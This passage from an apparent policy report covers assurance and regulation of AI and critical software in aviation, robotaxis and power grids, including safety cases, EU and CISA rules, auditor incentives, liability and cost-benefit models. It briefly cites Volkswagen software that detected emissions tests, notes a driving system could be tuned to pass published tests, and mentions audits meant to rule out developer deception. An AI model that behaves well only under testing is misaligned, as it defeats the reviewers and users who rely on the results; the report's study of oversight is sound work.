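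Prior approval, unlike a recall, lets a reviewer demand evidence before anyone is at risk, but it still depends on good tests. European authorities approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. A driving system tuned to published test scenarios could also pass without being safe in other situations. Nobody can yet use robotaxi crash rates to compare the two approaches, because Europe has had far fewer driverless miles than the United States.

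### Rules for AI in the grid

NERC's standards bind the companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid in North America. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards, and auditors check compliance. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The supplier of an AI controller has no direct duties under these standards, and NERC does not certify the controller. One standard requires operators to manage cybersecurity risks in the products they buy, but a secure controller can still send a wrong command.

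The electricity industry certifies some products. American utilities commonly require small inverters to pass laboratory tests under the UL 1741 standard, including tests of how they respond to abnormal voltage and frequency. Similar tests could expose many faults in a learned battery controller before utilities installed thousands of copies.

The EU's AI Act places duties on both suppliers and users of high-risk AI. Besides safety components in the electricity supply, this category includes those used to manage road traffic. Suppliers must:

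- manage risks throughout the system's life
- control the quality of its data
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- design it so that people can oversee it
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

A grid company that uses such a system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. But suppliers of AI for electricity and road traffic assess their own compliance, so the Act does not provide the independent review that aviation requires.

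These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars are a separate case because "road traffic" in the Act refers to systems such as traffic control. Vehicles stay under type-approval law, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules.

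The boundary is also unclear for grids. The Act defines safety components to include those whose failure would endanger people or property, which could easily cover a learned voltage controller. Its preamble, however, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as parts that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A supplier might therefore argue that a controller the grid depends on falls outside the high-risk category.

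The most specific public advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance written by nine agencies from seven countries. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also recommend limiting AI's control of equipment unless a person is involved, and keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

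Under the guidance, operators should set their own thresholds for switching the AI off. Its worked example, a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, has targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The example sets no figure for false alarms, though these must be rare, and alerts must give enough context to be useful without tiring operators. The guidance also recommends that operators keep improving their models with new data, whereas in aviation approval applies to one fixed version.

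### Writing a safety case

A reviewer needs to know how thousands of pages of tests, proofs and procedures support a decision. A safety case sets this out as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, which is facts such as test results; and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims.

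For the 20-megawatt grid battery with its rate limiter, the main claim might be that the AI cannot change the battery's output by more than 1,000 kilowatts in a second. The argument is that every AI command passes through the limiter, the limiter enforces the limit, and the battery follows the limiter's commands. Each of these three points needs its own evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that a reviewer should raise |
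|---|---|---|
| Every AI command passes through the limiter | Network diagram and a test of each connection | Can the supplier send commands through a maintenance link? |
| The limiter enforces the limit | Proof that the code meets its contract | Does the limiter use the battery's actual output after a restart? |
| The battery obeys the limiter | Measurements during installation | Do both devices use kilowatts? |

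One unanswered doubt defeats the main claim, even if the proof is correct. The main claim is also narrow, because a battery could satisfy it by charging smoothly even when the grid needs power. The full safety case therefore needs other claims about the direction and timing of commands.

Critics say that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, made this argument in 2011 and wanted analysts to look for ways a system could be unsafe. Her main example was the British Nimrod aircraft XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the team that prepared the Nimrod safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.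 The team left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the customer accepted the work as complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby, long-standing advocates of safety cases, want authors to search for doubts that could defeat each claim and record how they resolved them. This makes a one-sided argument easier to spot. But an author who wants approval may still choose weak doubts, so a separate team should write the last column of the table. That team could be judged on the serious problems it finds rather than on whether the release meets its date.

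Learned components create further problems for safety cases. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare AI with an existing system that nobody certified, so "no worse than before" may be a weak claim. They also note that a supplier can update a model outside its customer's control, which may invalidate the evidence without anyone at the grid company noticing. A safety case should therefore name the model version it covers and lapse when that version changes.

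### Scarce skills and closed suppliers

Independent review needs people who understand both the AI and the machine it controls. The Department of Transportation OIG found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to balance certification work with oversight. ERCOT's shortage of staff prepared for machine learning suggests that grid companies start from a weaker position. CISA warns that staff may misread an AI system's output or be unable to repair the system, and may gradually lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Companies could share specialist reviewers, but each operator would still need engineers who know its own network.

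Skilled reviewers also need information that suppliers often keep secret. CISA suggests that operators negotiate for it before they buy. A contract could require the supplier to:

- disclose which AI features a product contains and where its models run
- list the software components
- report evidence that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
- explain how it uses the operator's data
- let the operator switch AI features off

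A large utility may get these terms, but a small one has little leverage over a major AI company. Even this list leaves out the training data and the model's weights. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems and requires many component suppliers to agree in writing to give the system's supplier the information and technical access it needs.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine confidential material at companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models and publish only their conclusions. They define four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, depend heavily on what the company tells them, while auditors at the highest could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a utility that builds a control-room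 assistant on a commercial language model cannot get that degree of assurance. Even if it could, the audit would cover the developer in general, and the utility would still have to show that its own assistant is safe.

### Deadlines and reviewers' pay

The House committee gives unusually direct evidence of schedule pressure. Managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics after changes, to lower costs. After the first flight, it gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In 2018 a senior factory supervisor asked a manager to consider halting production over safety concerns, as the military would. By his account, the manager replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". This evidence shows why the people responsible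 for a release date should not also control the safety review, though it does not prove that a particular cut caused the crashes.

Paying reviewers creates a similar conflict. A developer can choose the auditor it expects to be lenient, and an auditor that refuses approval may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for favourable reviews, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for new ways to pay auditors. The conflict they describe is real, although several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI and could gain from more auditing. A group of utilities could apply NASA's solution by paying into a common fund that chooses the reviewers.

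### Divided liability

An AI system in a vehicle or grid may involve a model developer, an equipment maker, an installer and an operator. CISA advises them to agree on their responsibilities in advance to avoid confusion after an accident. If they don't, each may assume that another has tested the complete system.

In spring 2025, for example, Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, announced that it had completed its safety case and began driverless deliveries in Texas. Weeks later, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained some prototype parts. No regulator had demanded this, and Aurora said safety did not require it, but the company agreed.

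Courts can divide the blame after an accident. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been using the company's Autopilot system. Britain's 2024 law assigns more of the responsibility in advance. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and the company behind the system is responsible for its driving. The law also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

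New EU liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and let courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, a court can presume that its product was defective. This could help injured people obtain records that suppliers now keep secret.

Some grid operators face less pressure from liability. American utilities' terms of service often limit what customers can claim after an outage, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from many lawsuits. Because the threat of damages may not lead these operators to arrange independent review, regulators have more reason to require it.

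### When approval delays a safer product

Aviation's approval system is slow with products that do not fit existing rules. Several companies have spent years developing electric air taxis that take off vertically, but a subcommittee chairman said at a congressional hearing in December 2025 that none had yet been type-certified, according to Mondaq. Manufacturers complained of missing standards and an opaque process. The FAA may have to work out the requirements for each novel feature with the applicant in issue papers. It did this for the small Collins network, and the process took more than a year.

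A Senate bill that passed in committee in July 2026 would require the FAA to publish expected timelines and say when an issue paper is necessary. The House version was still pending at that time. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies have also agreed to streamline approvals and speed up the introduction of automated cockpit technology. These measures may shorten the wait for approval, but they will not by themselves provide the missing tests for learned components.

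Delaying approval can lead to more deaths if the new product is safer than what it replaces. Kalra and Groves of RAND estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing autonomous cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If robotaxis with half the human death rate were to take over 1% of American miles, delaying them by a year would lead to roughly 200 more deaths. If their death rate were twice the human rate, the same delay would prevent about 400 deaths.

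The argument therefore depends on evidence that the cars are already safer, which an approval process is supposed to examine. It is somewhat persuasive for Waymo, which has a strong injury record, and much less so for a company with few driverless miles. It also doesn't justify ignoring a specific hazard, such as cars that enter construction zones.

Demanding approval for new designs can also encourage companies to keep modifying old ones. The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Boeing successfully argued that installing a modern system to help crews prioritise warnings would be impractical and too expensive. It also presented MCAS as part of an existing function, partly to avoid more certification and training. An AI supplier could describe a new model as a routine update, so reviewers should decide how much review a change needs based on how it could affect the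 car or grid.

Lighter approval can work when a new device cannot interfere with existing protection. In 2014 the FAA simplified its approval of small-aircraft angle-of-attack indicators, which help pilots avoid losing lift. Manufacturers could build them to an industry standard, provided pilots used them only to supplement the required instruments. A grid company could treat an AI alarm assistant the same way if the original alarm list stayed on a separate screen and operators still had to check it.

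## Estimating the cost

An assurance budget has three parts. A developer pays once for the hazard analysis, requirements, proofs, tests and certification evidence. It pays for duplicate computers, sensors and power supplies in every unit it builds. It also pays to monitor the system and re-verify updates for as long as the product is in service. If the one-time work costs *F*, the extra parts cost *c* per unit, and monitoring and re-verification cost *r* a year, then *N* units in service for *T* years cost

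*F* + *cN* + *rT*.

Doubling the fleet halves each unit's share of *F* but doesn't change *c*. Most of the cost differences between aircraft, cars and grids follow from this.

### What each assurance level adds

Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, developers who follow DO-178C should satisfy every objective for their software's level, so costs rise in steps from one level to the next. Public estimates of those steps are few and weak. Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* gives the most detail, but his company sells DO-178C consulting and training. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (Dmitriev, Zafar and colleagues, 2020) repeats figures from a 2009 report by the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, gives second-hand figures for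 level A. The coverage requirements in the table come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025).

| DAL | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach | Published cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | None | Hilderman: 15% more than ordinary commercial software |
| C | 62 | Every statement | Hilderman: 35% more effort than D. Dmitriev and colleagues: can exceed 150% more than ordinary software |
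| B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision | Hilderman: a modest step above C, with no figure |
| A | 71 | Every condition shown to affect its decision | Hilderman: little more than B. *ESBMC*: about $100 a line |

Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, the largest increase, while moving from B to A adds two. Hilderman argues that level A products cost much more mainly because they need redundant hardware.

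Hilderman's percentages are hard to reconcile. An increase of 15% followed by one of 35% makes level C software cost about 55% more than ordinary software, yet he also gives 25% to 40% as the general increase. The Rockwell Collins figure is far higher, but part of the gap may come from wording. If the 2009 report meant that the total reached 150% of the ordinary cost, the increase would be 50%, close to Hilderman's 55%.

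*ESBMC* estimates that full certification of a complex level A system costs more than $25 million and takes at least five years, with engineers completing 3 to 12 lines of code a day. If an engineer costs $1,200 a day, each line costs $100 at 12 lines a day and $400 at three, so the $100 per line fits only the fastest of these engineers. The seL4 kernel and its first proof cost $362 a line, which is within that range.

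Better tools may lower these figures. Dmitriev and colleagues produced about 30 lines of code per person per day on a small system that disconnects an autopilot, compared with an industry figure of 15 at level C, but they skipped some of the manual checks that certification requires. Umer compared two level A projects at one company and found that the one with short development cycles took 76% less effort per requirement, though two projects are too few to tell how much of that came from the method.

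No comparable figures exist for learned components. Collins and the FAA needed more than a year to agree on evidence for one small network, and neither has published what that work cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate FAA and EASA processes would raise costs dramatically, but they give no estimate.

### Paying for correct software every year

The Space Shuttle shows how large the recurring part of the cost can become. Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) that about 260 people maintained its flight software on a budget of $35 million a year. The software had 420,000 lines of code, so NASA spent about $83 per line each year, or roughly twice that in today's money. The Shuttle flew seven times in 1996, so maintaining the software cost $5 million per flight. The last three versions had one known error each.

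NASA could justify this because an error could destroy an orbiter and kill its crew. The program also changed slowly and under strict control. A robotaxi company that releases new driving software every eight weeks would have to re-verify it six or seven times a year, so it has a much stronger reason to automate its tests.

Robotaxi companies have other recurring costs. *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* lists maintenance, remote operations, insurance and network infrastructure among the Chinese company's costs per vehicle. Lower insurance premiums may offset some safety spending. Premiums for Pony.ai's seventh-generation robotaxis fell by 19%, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, though a better safety record may not be the only reason.

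### What robotaxi hardware costs

The available prices cover whole vehicles, and most are estimates.

| Vehicle | Cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's older Jaguar | About $150,000 | Outside estimate |
| Waymo's newer Ojai | $70,000 to $125,000 | Range of outside estimates |
| Baidu's 2022 robotaxi | RMB 250,000, about $34,300 | Trade press |
| Pony.ai's 2027 robotaxi | Below RMB 230,000, about $33,000 | Company target |

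The Waymo figures come from Understanding Robots' *How Waymo plans to grow its fleet and stay ahead of Tesla*, which splits the $150,000 into $70,000 for the car, $30,000 for sensors and other hardware, and $50,000 for installing them. American tariffs of 102.5% on Chinese electric vehicles raise the cost of the Ojai. TechNode (2025) gives the Baidu figure and a wider range for Waymo, $100,000 to $200,000. *Pony.ai at Auto China 2026* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis have redundant computing, sensing and chassis systems. If Pony.ai meets its target, redundancy need not make a car expensive.

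None of these figures isolates the price of redundancy. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer with two independent halves that normally share the work and can each take over if the other has a fault, but it gives no price. Because both halves do useful work, the extra cost of redundancy is probably less than half the price of the computer. Similarly, Waymo's short-range lidar provides redundancy for its cameras but also measures distances that the cameras cannot measure well (Waymo, 2026).

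### The cost of averting one death

One way to judge such spending is to calculate its cost per death prevented. Suppose a carmaker adds a $2,000 backup computer to each of 100,000 vehicles, for a total of $200 million. Each vehicle drives 250,000 miles over its life, so the fleet drives 25 billion miles. If the computers prevent one death per billion miles, they prevent 25 deaths at a cost of $8 million each.

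American regulators compare such costs with the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to avert one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

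The backup computer therefore passes. Its benefit is 25 × $14.2 million, or $355 million. The carmaker could pay up to $3,550 per computer before the cost exceeded the benefit. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per death averted | Below $14.2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $8 million | Yes |
| Each vehicle drives 373,000 miles | $5.4 million | Yes |
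| Each vehicle drives 100,000 miles | $20 million | No |
| The computer costs $4,000 | $16 million | No |
| It prevents one death per 5 billion miles | $40 million | No |
| Half the deaths have a cause that also defeats the backup | $16 million | No |
| One-time engineering adds $50 million | $10 million | Yes |

The 373,000 miles correspond to the 600,000 km operating standard that Pony.ai uses to calculate its parts costs, according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025).

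The number of deaths prevented matters most and is the hardest to know. At 30 miles per hour, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours. If the main computer fails once in 100,000 hours, it will fail about 333 times over that distance. For a backup to prevent one death, as in the example, one of those 333 failures would have to be fatal without it. That seems possible for a driverless car in traffic. If the computer fails only once in a million hours, one failure in 33 would have to be fatal, which is harder to believe.

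Failures that the main system and its backup share reduce the backup's benefit but not its price. Once they account for more than about 44% of the deaths the backup was supposed to prevent, the cost per death averted rises above $14.2 million. With a second computer running the same networks, the share can easily exceed 44% if most fatal errors come from misreading the scene.

The cost also depends on how long a vehicle takes to drive its 250,000 miles. A robotaxi might take five years, while a private car could take 20. If analysts discount future benefits by 7% a year, the cost rises to about $9.8 million for the robotaxi and $15.1 million for the private car, so the same computer can be worth buying for the robotaxi but not for the private car. The example leaves out injuries, and including the prevented ones would improve the result for both vehicles.

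### Why fleet size changes the answer

The next table spreads the $25 million level A estimate over different numbers of units and compares it with the cost of adding a $2,000 part to each unit. An aircraft part would normally cost far more than $2,000, but using one price throughout makes the pattern easier to see.

| Product | Units | One-time cost per unit | Total cost of a $2,000 part |
|---|---|---|---|
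| Airliner | 1,000 | $25,000 | $2 million |
| Robotaxi | 4,000 | $6,250 | $8 million |
| Mass-produced car | 100,000 | $250 | $200 million |
| Grid control centre | 1 | $25 million | $2,000 |

A certification cost of $25,000 is 0.025% of the price of a $100 million airliner, or 33 cents per flight hour if the aircraft flies 75,000 hours over 25 years. Aircraft makers can therefore afford both rigorous development and several copies of each computer. A carmaker can afford the development too, but an extra part takes up a larger share of a car's much lower price, and the carmaker has to buy it for a much larger fleet. It therefore has a reason to spend more on engineering if that removes a component from each car.

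Robotaxi companies have small fleets for now. Understanding Robots puts Waymo's at about 4,000 vehicles, with a reported target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. In the worked example with $50 million of engineering, averting one death would cost $58 million with a fleet of 4,000 and $18 million with a fleet of 20,000. The cost drops below $14.2 million at about 32,000 vehicles. A strict cost-benefit test based on a young company's current fleet would therefore reject work that makes sense at the size the company plans to reach. Regulators should judge one-time safety work against the planned fleet.

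### How a utility pays

Grid control systems are expensive even without AI. In 2017, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, budgeted about $130 million to replace its market and dispatch software over several years. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, spent roughly $500 million, about twice an early budget, on systems for the new market design it launched in 2010. Both projects included much besides control, and neither operator has published the cost of assuring a learned controller.

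An investor-owned American utility cannot simply raise its prices to pay for such work. A state commission sets its rates so that its yearly revenue covers

operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × remaining investment).

Suppose a utility buys a $10 million fallback system that lasts ten years, and the commission allows a 7% return. In the first year customers pay $1 million for depreciation and $700,000 for the return, before taxes. Split among 500,000 customers, that is $3.40 each. A utility with 10,000 customers would have to charge $170 each for the same system, so small utilities have good reason to share one design and one set of evidence.

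The formula also gives utilities more reason to buy equipment than to maintain it. The utility earns a return on the fallback system but usually only recovers the cost of yearly re-testing. If that cost rises between rate reviews, shareholders generally pay the difference until the next one. The commission can also refuse to pass on to customers any spending it considers imprudent. Utilities may therefore be more willing to buy redundant hardware than to pay people to monitor a model for drift, even when monitoring would prevent more outages. Commissions could correct this by approving several years of re-verification along with the original purchase.

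To judge whether the system is worth buying, analysts can use the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour not delivered. A 2024 study for ERCOT put it at about $35,000. Losing 300 megawatts for four hours would cost customers $42 million. If the fallback reduces the frequency of such outages from one in 20 years to one in 100, it prevents an expected 0.4 outages over its ten-year life, a benefit of $16.8 million. After the purchase price, this leaves $680,000 a year for re-testing and monitoring. But customers receive that benefit, so a utility that considers only its own accounts may decide against the system.

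### Saving money with a small monitor

Developers can reduce the one-time cost by reserving the most rigorous work for the monitor, switch and fallback. At the same $1,200 a day, developing a system with a million lines of conventional code entirely to level A would cost between $100 million and $400 million. If these safety-critical parts need only 20,000 lines, they would cost $2 million to $8 million. The rest would cost about $78 million at level C, where engineers write 15 lines a day. The total saving would be between $20 million and $314 million.

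Hilderman's view that DAL B and A add little to the cost of DAL C suggests that the saving is near the lower end of the range. Aviation developers cannot save much more than that, because the AI function must still meet at least DAL C, and the step up from DAL D is expensive. Carmakers and grid companies have no such minimum and could save more, but they would then rely more heavily on the monitor. For the neural network itself, the comparison with DAL A is hypothetical, because regulators do not yet accept any method of developing one to that level.

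The saving largely disappears if the monitor uses the AI's perception, because engineers would then have to assure that perception as rigorously as the monitor. A separate sensor avoids this but adds to the cost of every vehicle. At $500 each, sensors for 100,000 cars cost $50 million, which is more than the low estimate of the saving and much less than the high one. Sensors for 4,000 robotaxis cost $2 million, which is easy to justify on either estimate. A large carmaker needs better figures before choosing a design for its whole fleet, and could get them by recording the hours its own engineers spend on a small monitor.

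A grid company often already has the separate measurements a monitor needs. For example, a battery's rate limiter can read actual output from an existing meter, so the monitor may add little hardware cost. The company still has to pay to process those measurements separately if the AI and the monitor would otherwise both depend on the same estimate of the grid's state.
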